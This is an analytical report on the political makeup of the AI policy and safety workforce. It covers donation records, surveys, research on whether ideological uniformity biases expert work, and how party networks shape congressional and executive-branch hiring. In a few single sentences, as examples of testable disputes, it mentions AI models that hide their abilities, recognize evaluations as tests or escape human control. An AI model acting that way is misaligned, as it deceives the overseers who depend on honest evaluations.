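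Policy interests also influence which office people choose. A Democrat who wants to work on export controls might well have joined the Republican staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025 or 2026, because Republicans held the majority and set the committee's agenda. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum", but the newspaper reported no figures on their politics.

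A fellowship outside AI suggests that placements don't split evenly between the parties by default. *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026), the American Political Science Association's list for its congressional fellowship, shows 17 fellows in the personal offices of Democrats and two in those of Republicans. Eight more work for committees, with no party listed. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so a lack of Republican offices can't explain the gap. The fellows may have preferred Democrats, or Republican members may have been less interested in hosting political scientists. By comparison, the AI programs have done well at reaching Republican offices, whatever the politics of the people they send.

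### What political donations reveal

Donation records are better evidence of a person's own politics than their host office is, but they cover only people who donate. The most detailed analyses cover AI companies. *Anthropic*, a page in Transformer's tracker of AI election money, lists $5.29 million in donations from the company's employees. About two thirds went to groups that work with both parties, mainly the Public First network. About $780,000 went to seven candidates, all Democrats. One researcher gave another $790,000 to a super PAC supporting Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who wrote the state's law on advanced AI.

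Anthropic's staff gave $100,000 to Public First's Democratic arm and $105,000 to its Republican arm. About 94 percent of the money that clearly went to one party's side was Democratic, or 89 percent without the researcher's gifts to the Bores super PAC.

But the tracker covers only groups and candidates in races where AI is an issue, so it would miss an employee's gift to an unrelated Republican senator. It also doesn't separate party loyalty from support for a policy. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that the top recipients of direct gifts from Anthropic staff were Bores and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on the same subject. A donor who cared only about AI safety would have had good reason to support both, whatever their party. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to each of Public First's party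 arms, as one would expect from such a donor.

Few of his colleagues have done the same. The tracker lists only two Anthropic employees as donors to the Republican arm. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported a similarly short list in April, with a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe. If policy alone explained the giving, more of it would probably go to Republicans who favor safety rules. But there may have been fewer of them to support, and their campaigns may have asked Anthropic's staff for money less often.

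Employees of other technology companies also favor Democrats. Transformer's tracker lists $274,451 in donations from Google staff in AI-related races. Republicans received 7 percent of that, nearly all of which went to Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, found that 15 percent of donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta went to Republicans in an earlier midterm campaign. Anthropic's staff therefore resemble the rest of their industry more than they resemble the country. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pardes and Burke looked at giving in general rather than only AI-related races.

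Counting dollars can also give the opposite impression from counting donors. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, examined filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 16 OpenAI employees gave a total of $86,000 to Bores. Company president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to the networks of Leading the Future, which supports candidates of both parties, and MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Judged by dollars, OpenAI would look far friendlier to Trump than most of its politically active employees appear to be.

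Even less is known about staff at AI safety nonprofits. Transformer found that employees of Coefficient Giving, the research group Redwood Research and the career advice charity 80,000 Hours had also donated to Bores or Wiener, but it published no breakdown of their giving by party. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main donor.) The conservative Bull Moose Project calculated in *The $43 Billion Machine* that 99.8 percent of more than $611 million in political giving by a group of very rich donors went to Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz gave $135 million of the total, none of it to Republicans. Those figures help explain why Republicans distrust the field's money, but they cover the field's funders rather than its staff.

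The policy staff whose politics matter most for this question may also be the least likely to appear in donation records. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay by a donor who cares mainly about AI safety, describes a worry that giving to Democrats makes it harder to work in a Republican administration. People who hope to work for the government therefore have a strong reason to leave no record of donations.

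### Why the field leans left

Age, sex and region explain only a little. YouGov's figures make a rough test possible:

- Americans under 30 lean left, by 28 percent to 21.
- People in the West lean left by only 31 percent to 29.
- Men lean right, by 40 percent to 24.

If these three effects are independent, so that each changes the ratio of left to right by the same proportion in every group, young men in the West would lean left by about 1.5 to 1, a tenth of the ratio in the EA Survey. Men make up 69 percent of respondents to the EA Survey and about nine in ten of AE Studio's alignment researchers, which should pull the field to the right. Youth also matters less than it might seem, because the survey's median respondent is 31, and Americans between 30 and 44 lean right.

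Where people live probably matters more than the regional figures suggest. The San Francisco Bay Area is much further left than the West as a whole, and about nine in ten voters in Washington, DC, chose Kamala Harris in 2024. But the causes are hard to separate, because people move to these cities partly for the local politics and partly for jobs that attract graduates.

Education is a strong candidate for explaining the rest of the gap. Nearly 80 percent of the EA Survey respondents who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30 percent had attended one in the top 25. Americans with graduate degrees vote more Democratic than other Americans, and the most selective universities have few conservatives. YouGov did not break its results down by education, so a direct comparison isn't possible. Education alone would have to multiply the ratio of left to right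 by about ten to explain the rest of the gap, and that seems too much. Income usually rises with education but would shift the ratio toward the right, since Americans with family incomes above $100,000 lean right by 40 percent to 31.

Religion may explain some of the remaining imbalance. Earlier EA surveys found a largely nonreligious community, and religious Americans are more likely to be Republicans. The 2024 survey did not ask about religion because its organizers rotate some questions to save space. A nonreligious majority could deter religious conservatives even if nobody mentioned politics, and few members would know religious conservatives through a church.

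On AE Studio's measures of moral outlook, both effective altruists and alignment researchers put little value on traditionalism, roughly the respect for inherited customs and authority. Effective altruists valued compassion more than the researchers did, while the researchers leaned more toward liberty. This fits the political results. Nearly half of the alignment researchers were not progressive, but only four were conservative. Most of the other non-progressives held centrist, libertarian or more unusual views. A less progressive culture therefore doesn't automatically bring in conservatives, and recruiting more libertarians would not add many people who think like Josh Hawley.

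Whether moral outlook causes the lean is less clear. Low traditionalism is almost part of what "not conservative" means, so the finding may be the same fact in other words. Effective altruism could also attract people who are already untraditional, since it involves caring as much about strangers abroad, animals and future generations as about people closer to home. Joining might then make them even less traditional.

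Self-selection can continue long after the ideas that started it have changed. Almost 46 percent of respondents to the EA Survey were vegetarian or vegan. A conservative student at an AI event where nearly everyone eats the same diet, knows the same people and uses the same terms may decide that the field isn't for her, even if nobody is rude to her. Recruitment through acquaintances then maintains the imbalance.

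The evidence for deliberate exclusion is weak. Published figures don't show how many conservatives apply to AI policy fellowships or how often they succeed, although recruiters report several obstacles. The EA Survey weakly suggests that people on the right leave more often. Its organizers could match only 12 of the 79 right-leaning respondents from 2022 with a response in 2024, compared with about 20 if they had matched them at the same rate as people on the left. The gap might be due to chance, and some people who seem to have left may have just skipped the survey or used a different email address. The gap is also too small to explain the field's lean, because only about 3 percent of respondents were on the right to begin with.

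Several of these causes probably worked together, and the data don't allow anyone to say how much each contributed.

### A survey of the policy workforce

Instead of recruiting through a forum post, a survey that settled the question would start from a list of everyone in the United States who works mainly on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies, think tanks, advocacy groups and companies. Staff directories, fellowship announcements and think tank websites would supply most of the names. A pollster whom both parties trusted would invite a random sample, guarantee anonymity and publish the response rate for each kind of employer.

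A survey would need more than a single left-right scale, which can't identify libertarians and is of little use for foreign respondents. It should also cover party identity, recent votes, views on economic and social issues, and how the person entered the field. If 10 percent of the workforce were Republican, 400 replies from a random sample would be enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Asking the same questions of staff who work on other technology issues would show whether AI policy staff lean further to one side than they do.

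Researchers could use voter rolls to check the party registration of people who refuse to answer surveys. Maryland and the District of Columbia record party registration, but Virginia, where many Washington staff live, does not. Registration is an imperfect guide in the capital because some Republicans register as Democrats to vote in the primaries that decide most local elections.

To distinguish self-selection from exclusion, fellowships would also need to ask applicants about their politics in an anonymous survey separate from the application. They could then compare the share of conservatives among applicants, finalists, fellows, and those still working in policy two years later. If conservatives were 5 percent at every stage, the shortage would begin before anyone applied. If they were 15 percent of applicants but 5 percent of fellows, the programs would need to check whether differences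 in qualifications explained the drop or selectors were turning conservatives away.

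## Whether political uniformity harms expert judgment

A field in which nearly everyone shares one political outlook could suffer in three ways. Its members may accept wrong conclusions because nobody wants to challenge the ones they like. They may never ask questions that people with other politics would raise. Outsiders may distrust their work even when it is right. Most research on these harms concerns academics, particularly psychologists, rather than policy staff. *Has the liberal bias in psychology contributed to the replication crisis?* (Singal, 2019) reports that liberals outnumber conservatives among psychologists by roughly 14 to 1, which is close to the ratio of left to right in the EA Survey.

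### The debate in social psychology

Duarte and colleagues (2015) make the best-known version of the argument in *Political diversity will improve social psychological science*. They start from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. They argue that people with opposite biases check each other's work in a politically mixed field, whereas few people in a uniform field will challenge a weak study if they like its conclusion.

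Shared values can also affect which questions researchers ask. A psychologist who asks why some people deny the benefits of a policy has already assumed that the policy has benefits, and colleagues who agree with her may not notice the assumption. Researchers may avoid topics whose results could embarrass their own side. Even if a field's work is unbiased, outsiders who know how its members vote may discount it.

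Crawford (2015), who co-wrote the paper, reports in *Political diversity in social psychology* that the journal printed 33 commentaries on it by other scholars. *On the history of political diversity in social psychology* (Binning and Sears, 2015) disputes the claim that the field was once politically mixed. It argues that the field's politics had been fairly stable, and that the field had defined social problems from a liberal perspective since at least the 1930s. If that is right, nobody can test the theory by comparing today's psychology with a more balanced past. *Diverse crowds using diverse methods improves the scientific dialectic* (Motyl and Iyer, 2015) agrees that the field needed more political diversity but calls for more religious and methodological diversity too.

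Crawford, Duarte and colleagues kept to their original view in *It may be harder than we thought* (2015), while conceding in the title that the task might be difficult. The exchange was mostly about whether the proposed mechanisms were plausible. Later studies tried to measure their effects.

### Political views and research findings

In the most direct test, 158 social scientists in 71 teams used the same data to examine whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before they began, the organizers asked them whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates of the effect, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) later compared these estimates with the teams' opinions on immigration.

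| Teams' view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Gap from moderates after adjustment | Average score from reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | 0.35 |
| In favor | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |

A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social programs. The groups' average estimates differ little, but the gap between the two opposed groups grows to 0.085 once Borjas and Breznau adjust for the teams' disciplines, skills and experience. That gap is like moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

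Five research design decisions accounted for about two thirds of the gap. One was whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country or by the number arriving each year. Each choice was defensible, but only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the methods but not the results, rated both groups' methods lower than those of the moderate teams.

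Writing in City Journal, Borjas and Breznau warned that a scientific consensus can be biased when most researchers lean the same way. Their own figures suggest that a few dissenters could offset much of that bias. The average of all 71 teams would be only about 0.005 above the moderates' figure, because the nine anti-immigration teams strayed further from it than the much larger pro-immigration group did. Without those nine, the average would be about 0.014 above, although nine teams are too few to establish that dissenters have this effect.

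The effect may not be real. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, found that it depended on how Borjas and Breznau had classified the teams' disciplines. Adjusting for discipline meant comparing teams within the same category, so four teams that were alone in their categories dropped out of the comparison, along with their 80 estimates. Those estimates contradicted the theory, and once Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a post on the dispute. Only Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants of it gave a significant positive result.

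A reader of that post also noted that some libertarians favor immigration because they hope it will reduce support for social programs, so it isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher should want.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied making a coding error and stood by their conclusions. They had run 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88 percent of them, at a looser standard of significance than most sciences use. The statistician Andrew Gelman mocked their reply in *The new rule in economics* for loosening the standard further. But he also noted that a noisy estimate is still some evidence about the direction of an effect if nobody selected it for its result. Here each side chose which versions to run. The experiment is still good evidence that competent people can get very different answers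 from the same data, but it does little to show that politics is the reason.

Economists' published work provides a larger sample, and economics has enough Republicans for a comparison. One study of California voter rolls found 2.8 Democrats per Republican among economists, compared with 44 among sociologists. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022), in *Political Language in Economics*, identified some economists' politics from campaign donations and petitions. They trained software to predict those politics from the phrases in academic articles, then applied it to other economists. They compared the predictions with the results of 197 papers on questions relevant to policy, such as the effects of minimum wages and job training.

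One analysis found that economists whose writing resembled that of conservatives tended to report results that favored conservative policies. In research on taxing high earners, for example, a standard formula sets the best top tax rate at 1/(1 + 1.5*e*), where *e* measures how strongly top incomes respond to taxes. The best rate is 84 percent if *e* is about 0.13 and 58 percent if it is about 0.48. The analysis estimated that moving from the most left-wing to the most right-wing authors in this literature would change the estimate of *e* by roughly that much.

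Jelveh and colleagues found that the pattern disappeared for estimates with no clear political meaning, such as the value of recreational areas. It remained when they predicted politics from only the first half of each economist's papers, which makes it less likely that economists changed their politics to fit their results. But they don't claim that politics caused the differences, and conservatives may choose different methods for good reasons. When they used only economists whose politics they knew from donations or petitions, they had 31 papers, too few for a significant result.

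Psychology offers evidence against the theory. If reviewers in a liberal field accept weak studies when their conclusions are liberal, those studies should fail more often when other researchers repeat them. Reinero, Wills and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?*, using 194 articles whose studies other researchers had already tried to repeat. Six doctoral students with varied politics and an online sample of Americans rated the political slant of each article's summary. Liberal findings replicated about as well as conservative ones. Slant explained less than 2 percent of the variation in replication success, according to Singal's account of an early version of the paper.

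The researchers also found modest evidence that strongly slanted work of either kind was less reliable. In that early version, work that students rated as strongly slanted was 34 percent less likely to replicate, while work that the public rated that way was only 6 percent less likely. Most articles had little political content. The researchers concluded that psychologists' politics were "not tightly coupled" with the slant of their literature, according to PsyPost's *Political slant of psychological research does not appear to affect study replicability*. They also cautioned that articles someone has tried to replicate don't represent the whole field.

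Together, these studies give little reason to distrust a finding merely because a left-leaning field produced it. The risk of bias looks greater when the answer has an obvious political use and researchers have many defensible ways to reach it. Both conditions apply much more to an estimate of what licensing would cost AI startups than to a count of how many passwords a model can steal.

### Questions that nobody asks

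Honeycutt and Jussim (2023) argue that social scientists have let political bias undercut both the validity and the credibility of their work. Replication can't settle that complaint, because a result can replicate even if the question was loaded, and there is no result to replicate when nobody ran the study.

Specialization in economics gives some indirect evidence. Jelveh and colleagues found that economists in finance and macroeconomics leaned further right than average, while labor economists leaned further left. Economists' politics may influence their choice of subject, or working on a subject may influence their politics. If the choice of subject is even part of the explanation, a profession that lost most of its conservatives would probably study finance less and wages more, even if every paper was sound.

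In AI policy, it is easier to imagine political uniformity causing a team to miss questions than to produce false results. A team drafting rules for children's chatbots might spend weeks on age checks without asking whether parents or a federal agency should decide what is suitable. Conservatives who write about AI have raised family authority, religious belief and the dignity of work, and teams recruited from communities with few religious members may overlook all of these. One person who knows the subject well could fix such an omission in a single meeting, whereas fixing biased analysis requires somebody to go through every step of the work.

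### How politically mixed groups work

On Wikipedia, many people with different politics have to write articles together. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, studied more than 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. They judged editors' politics by how much each had written in articles about American conservatism and American liberalism, and used software to rate the quality of each article. Articles by politically mixed teams received higher ratings on average, even after adjustments for length, number of edits and editors' experience.

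They scored editors' politics from −1 to +1 and measured a team's political spread by the variance of those scores, so a one-unit increase is the difference between a team of politically identical editors and a team split evenly between the two extremes. Their main figure is that a one-unit increase multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19 for political articles. The odds roughly doubled for articles on social issues and science. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of 0.04 would raise the odds by about 12 percent for political articles and 3 percent for science articles.

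The articles' discussion pages suggest why politically mixed teams did better. Mixed teams argued more, but with fewer abusive comments. The most mixed third of teams covered a range of topics about 6 percent narrower than the least mixed third, but used a vocabulary 23 percent more varied, so they apparently spent more effort on different ways of describing the same disputes. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, especially the one requiring a neutral point of view. This is consistent with opponents finding each other's errors, but gives less support to the idea that they bring up more subjects.

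The measure of editors' politics was checked against only 28 survey responses and matched the editors' stated party fairly weakly. Editors also chose which articles to work on, so the mixed teams may have attracted people who were unusually good at arguing with opponents. Assigning a Democrat and a Republican to the same office might work less well. However, *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of Wikipedias in the closely related languages of the former Yugoslavia, also treats political division among the Serbian site's editors as a strength.

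Mixed teams also have drawbacks. Many editors disliked having to persuade stubborn opponents of things they considered obvious, and earlier research found that members of diverse groups often think their work is worse than it is. When a lone editor tried to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group, the conflict was more bitter than on balanced teams and often ended with someone banned. An organization that adds one conservative to a team of ten progressives may see similar conflict, or the conservative may learn to keep quiet.

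Wikipedia also has conditions that most groups lack. It publishes only one article on each subject, so opponents can't easily leave and write their own. It also has detailed rules and moderators who can stop disputes. Mixed groups without rules or a common product have less reason to stay together, and advocacy groups can split when a disagreement becomes unpleasant enough.

### Trust from outsiders

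The best experiment on trust tested the effect of the scientific journal *Nature*'s October 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president. In the summer of 2021, Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, surveyed 4,260 Americans. Half of them read about the endorsement and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on how well informed it was, a drop more than twice the existing gap between them and Biden supporters. They also considered it more biased. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s fell from 37 to about 23 percent. The endorsement barely raised Biden supporters' trust and did little to change anyone's view of either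 candidate.

People who hadn't expected *Nature* to make an endorsement reacted more strongly. This suggests they were learning something about the journal, rather than just reacting to a mention of politics. It also means an institution with a reputation for neutrality may have more to lose than one that everyone already considers partisan.

The loss of trust in scientists in general was much smaller, between 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin (2024) confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence for this wider effect. They checked Zhang's methods by reanalyzing his data and did not run a second experiment. The psychologist Stewart-Williams cites separate research by Cory Clark and colleagues in which politicized institutions lost trust even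 among people who shared their politics.

It is unclear how far Zhang's result extends, a concern that *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal* (2023) also raises. Endorsing a candidate is different from supporting a policy. Zhang cites an experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating climate policies. An AI expert might therefore argue for mandatory testing without losing much credibility, yet lose credibility with half her audience by endorsing a senator who supports it.

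Neither experiment tested what happens when outsiders learn that an organization's staff all vote the same way. A Republican aide may infer from a think tank's staff list the kind of political preference that *Nature* stated openly, but she may also care more about whether the think tank's recent memos were accurate. The evidence supports advising against endorsements more strongly than it supports hiring for political balance.

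### Small teams working on AI

Some of the academic studies apply to AI policy better than others. Articles in Shi's sample had an average of between 75 and 122 editors, depending on the subject. By contrast, a congressional office may have one person who understands AI, and even a well-staffed think tank project may have only four or five. In a team of four, personality and expertise could easily matter more than politics, and there may be nobody who can correct the expert everyone relies on.

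Party may also be the wrong kind of difference to look for. Borjas and Breznau asked their researchers for their opinions on immigration laws, the subject of the study, rather than how they voted. The closest equivalent in AI would be a person's opinion on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and whether regulation would help. A Democrat and a Republican who both put the chance at 20 percent may make the same mistakes, and another Democrat who puts it at 0.1 percent is more likely to question the assumptions they share.

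A group catches more mistakes when its members overlook different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each miss 30 percent of the flaws in a plan for testing a model. If their blind spots are unrelated, only 9 percent of the flaws will get past both. If they learned the subject from the same teachers and always overlook the same flaws, 30 percent will get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A Republican and a Democrat from the same fellowship could overlook mostly the same flaws on technical questions. They would probably overlap less on political questions, such as whether governors will accept a bill that overrides state laws.

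A security engineer who doubts that AI will escape human control might contribute more to a review of safety tests than a second political scientist from a different party than the first. But a team that wants to know how a proposal will sound to Republican legislators needs Republicans, and a progressive who shares the engineer's doubts can't fill that role.

Differences over risk can also stop work. Two colleagues may be unable to agree on what a bill is for if one thinks catastrophe is imminent and the other thinks the idea is silly. In a congressional office, the elected member settles such arguments by choosing the aim, and the staff then look for errors in the plan. An aide with two hours to answer an amendment can't debate its premises at length, but a think tank spending six months on a licensing proposal can.

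### Adversarial collaboration

Opponents who don't belong on the same permanent team can still work together on a single project. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and publish the result jointly. They can also agree beforehand on what would count against each side. The replication study by Reinero and colleagues was an adversarial collaboration, with methods and analyses registered in advance. One of its authors, Jarret Crawford, had also co-written the 2015 paper calling for more political diversity, so critics can't easily dismiss its reassuring result as the work of people who wanted to defend psychology.

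The method suits disputes about AI that can be tested. A researcher who fears that models hide their abilities and one who doubts it could agree, before seeing any data, on a test and on which results would change their minds. An organization with almost no conservatives on its staff could do the same with a conservative think tank, on a question such as how much a testing requirement would cost small companies. This would be much faster than changing who works there.

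Adversarial collaboration requires opponents who are willing to participate, and they may agree only to test something too minor to embarrass either side. It can't settle disagreements about values, such as whether children should have chatbots at all. One successful example can't show that such studies are generally more accurate than ordinary ones. Blind review of methods is an easier alternative that might help. In the immigration experiment, reviewers gave lower marks to the more ideological teams without seeing their results. But Borjas and Breznau point out that those reviewers may have preferred conventional designs, and an unconventional design is sometimes better.

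### A study that could settle the question

A good study would separate the effect of party from the effect of views on risk. Researchers could recruit people with experience in technology policy and randomly assign them to teams of four. Half the teams would have two Democrats and two Republicans, and the other half would each have four members of the same party. In half of the mixed teams and half of the single-party teams, all four members would share a view of catastrophic risk. In the remaining teams, members would be evenly divided on it.

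The researchers would give every team the same draft bill and the same plan for testing an AI model, both containing planted errors. Some errors would be technical, such as a test that a model could recognize as a test. Others would be political, such as a clause that most governors would oppose. Each team would also list the questions it wanted answered before a vote. Reviewers from both parties would judge whether the questions were useful, without knowing which team had written them. The researchers would record how long the work took and how many teams failed to agree on a final memo.

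The study would need about 64 mixed and 64 uniform teams, or 512 people, to have a good chance of detecting a moderate effect of party (half a standard deviation). The uniform teams should include as many Republican teams as Democratic ones, so 256 participants would have to be Republicans. That many would be hard to find within AI policy, but researchers could recruit from other areas of technology policy, or put each person on several teams and adjust for the repetition.

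A second, cheaper experiment could test whether authors' politics affect readers' trust. Congressional staff would all read the same accurate memo on AI. Researchers would tell some that its authors were all Democrats, some that they were all Republicans, and some that they came from both parties, and would tell the rest nothing about the authors' politics. They would then record who asked for the full report. If Republican aides requested it equally often in all four groups, the politics of a think tank's staff would matter less than supporters of balance believe. If their requests fell sharply only when the authors were all Democrats, even a technically excellent team would have a practical reason to recruit some Republicans.

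## How party networks decide who gets hired

The field's political lean matters largely because some offices consider party when they hire AI experts. Party ties are nearly required for senior jobs with members of Congress and for political appointments, but until recently they had little visible effect on the careers of civil servants, who do most of the government's technical work.

### Personal offices in Congress

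Many congressional staff start as interns or campaign workers. They move on to answering voters' letters and then become legislative assistants, each of whom handles several policy subjects. A legislative director and a chief of staff rank above them. Offices advertise some of these jobs, but a chief of staff with a vacancy usually also asks colleagues in her party for names. She already has a good idea of how someone who worked for a friend behaves under pressure, and she knows that someone from the campaign wants the member to win.

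An AI specialist from a laboratory has neither kind of reference. A placement fellowship substitutes for one, because the office can watch the fellow work for a year before deciding whether to offer a permanent job.

*The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2021) has the best data on how far party limits these careers. It covers the personal staffs of House members from 1993 to the start of 2011. Of the 12,938 people who held senior or policy jobs, fewer than 50 worked for members of both parties. That comparison exaggerates the barrier, since most of these people worked for only one member. But among the roughly 1,550 (about 12 percent) who held such jobs with two or more members, at most one in 30 crossed party lines. If they had moved between offices at random, about half would have. The invented pipeline of 100 people assumed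 that 5 percent of those outside the ruling party would get jobs, which looks high for House personal offices.

Montgomery and Nyhan suggest several causes. Long hours and falling pay deter people without strong party views. Staff who hope to become lobbyists have a reason to stay loyal to their party, because lobbying firms increasingly hire along party lines. Members also want aides with connections in the party. As a new senator, Barack Obama hired Pete Rouse, who had been chief of staff to the Democratic leader Tom Daschle and knew the Senate far better than he did.

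The data don't show how much of the pattern comes from members rejecting applicants from the other party and how much comes from staff who would never apply to work for it. If staff preferences explain most of it, an AI specialist with weak party views who is willing to work for either side faces a lower barrier than it appears from the data. The data also cover all policy subjects and end more than 15 years ago, though Congress has not become less partisan since.

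Staff who move between offices appear to take their habits with them. Members who had shared a chief of staff or legislative director were more alike in how effectively they moved bills than their party status, seniority and committee posts would predict. Members who had shared senior or policy staff also voted more alike. Similar members may simply hire similar people, so as a check, Montgomery and Nyhan designed the same test for junior staff, who have little influence over votes. If the effect is real, an aide who learns to write a good AI testing bill in one office can spread that knowledge to others, but almost always within one party, so expertise has to reach each party separately. In the Congress that began in 2001, Montgomery and Nyhan found no links between Democratic and Republican members through shared senior or policy staff.

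### Committee staff and Nathaniel Moran's AI fellow

Most technical knowledge in Congress comes from committee staff. Irwin describes how they prepare briefings for members, whose personal staff then adapt the material to each member's priorities. The chair and staff director choose the majority staff, while the senior member of the other party chooses the minority staff. Committees find candidates through much the same referrals as personal offices do, but put more weight on subject knowledge. Since the majority hires most of the staff, it also hires most of the AI experts.

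Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who began recruiting an AI fellow in October 2026, wants this kind of expert in his personal office. The fellow will work only on AI, alongside the legislative aide who already covers the subject. Moran told Irwin that in other offices AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle." Irwin found no other House member who had directly recruited someone to work only on AI, though an outside fellow may be working only on AI in another member's office.

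Moran has more use for an expert than most members. In June he introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require leading companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their models. But he sits on none of the committees whose staff handle major AI legislation. He belongs to the select committee on China, which has technology specialists but can't send a bill to the House floor. From January he will also be in the minority, with fewer Republican committee experts to call on.

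Moran asked for expertise in AI, policy research or national security in his announcement. A technologist who has never worked on a campaign could qualify, although Moran may still prefer a conservative. Irwin reports that others expect more members to follow Moran's example. If they do, the minority party could keep some expertise in personal offices when its committee staff shrinks. But with only one expert per office, that expertise is lost when the expert or the member leaves.

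### One specialist after the House changes hands

Suppose a Republican computer scientist came to Washington on a fellowship in 2024. A Republican member's legislative director liked her work and recommended her to a House committee, where she now writes AI bills for the majority staff. The committee has 60 employees, 40 working for the Republican majority and 20 for the Democratic minority. These numbers are invented, but the two-to-one split is roughly what is usual in the House.

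In January the Democrats get the 40 jobs and the Republicans get the 20, so at least 20 Republicans have to leave. The senior Republican on the committee decides who stays. He may reasonably keep a lawyer who can cover five subjects over a specialist who covers one, so even the committee's best AI expert could lose her job.

| Job | Until January 2027 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| House committee, majority staff | Open to her | Closed, because Democrats hire |
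| House committee, minority staff | Closed, because Democrats hire | Open, with half as many posts |
| Republican personal offices in the House | About 220 | At most 175 |
| Political appointment in an agency | Open if she passes the White House's screening | The same |
| Career job in an agency | Open | Open |

Other Republicans will compete for the remaining jobs. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024 and will have at most 175 in January, so at least 45 fewer offices will be hiring Republicans. Montgomery and Nyhan counted five and a half to seven senior and policy staff per member, which implies roughly 250 to 315 fewer jobs, before any committee cuts. Senate jobs will do little to offset these losses because Republicans are losing control there too, along with committee posts.

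She could apply to the committee's new Democratic staff, who need her skills. Past hiring suggests her chances are low, and if she got the job she might struggle to return to a Republican office. Moran's fellowship would suit her better, as would a think tank, where she could wait for her party to win again.

A Democrat with the same training and two years on the minority staff would have much better job prospects, because her side of the committee would have twice as many posts and dozens of new members would be looking for aides. But only the Republican has a realistic chance of a political appointment under Trump.

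### Political appointments and loyalty screening

A president has more than 4,000 positions to fill, more than 1,300 of which require Senate confirmation, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026). An AI policy specialist would more likely enter through Schedule C, a category of confidential and policy jobs ranging from junior assistants to chiefs of staff. Another route is a political post in the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers. The White House's personnel office selects people for both, consulting the agencies to varying degrees. Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership* notes that these candidates face little or no independent check on whether they can do the job. A Commerce Department official who wants a particular AI expert as an adviser therefore also needs the White House's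 approval.

Work on filling these jobs starts long before the election. Between 2021 and 2024, three outside groups prepared for a second Trump administration: the America First Policy Institute, the Center for Renewing America and the Heritage Foundation. Brookings credits this preparation for the speed of Trump's early appointments. In the first quarter of 2025 he made 289 nominations, more than six times as many as in the same period of his first term.

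The Heritage Foundation led Project 2025, which wrote a plan for the next conservative administration and built a database of people to carry it out. Paul Dans, the project's director, thought of the database as a "conservative LinkedIn". ProPublica describes his sketch of a file for a sample applicant named Betsy Ross. The file listed the conservative organization that had suggested her, the agencies considering her, her progress through training sessions and any "red flags". It also had room for a report on her online history and her answers to a questionnaire about her beliefs.

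Groups such as American Moment, which trains young conservatives for government jobs, fit easily into this kind of system because they can provide both training and a recommendation. An AI expert whom no conservative organization knows starts without such a recommendation.

The database had more than 4,000 entries by November 2023, and the organizers wanted to recruit 20,000 people, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2023). They asked applicants to name the person and the book that had most influenced their political philosophy. In 2025 a website that publishes leaked data released more than 13,000 responses. The Bulwark's *The Trump Admin Appointees Who Love Buchanan and Bukele* matched some of them to people who had since taken government jobs, though none of those officials confirmed filling in the form. The matches don't prove that the database got these people their jobs, since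 some may have had better connections elsewhere. Three self-described liberals also admitted filling in the questionnaire, either to disrupt the project or to keep an eye on it.

After the 2024 election, candidates applied through the transition team's website. *Trump Transition Team Insists Applicants’ Conflicts of Interest ‘Must Be Remedied’* (Rumpf) reports that they had to say which part of Trump's campaign message appealed to them most, how they had helped the campaign, and whether anyone on the transition team had referred them. They also listed their social media accounts. Screeners then looked for disagreements with Trump, and a negative post or a photograph with one of his opponents was enough to stop some applications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (2025). Officials told some candidates to supply references from people whose loyalty the team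 had already established. Fortune (2025) reported that in interviews, the White House asked several candidates to name the winner of the 2020 election and their favorite of Trump's executive orders.

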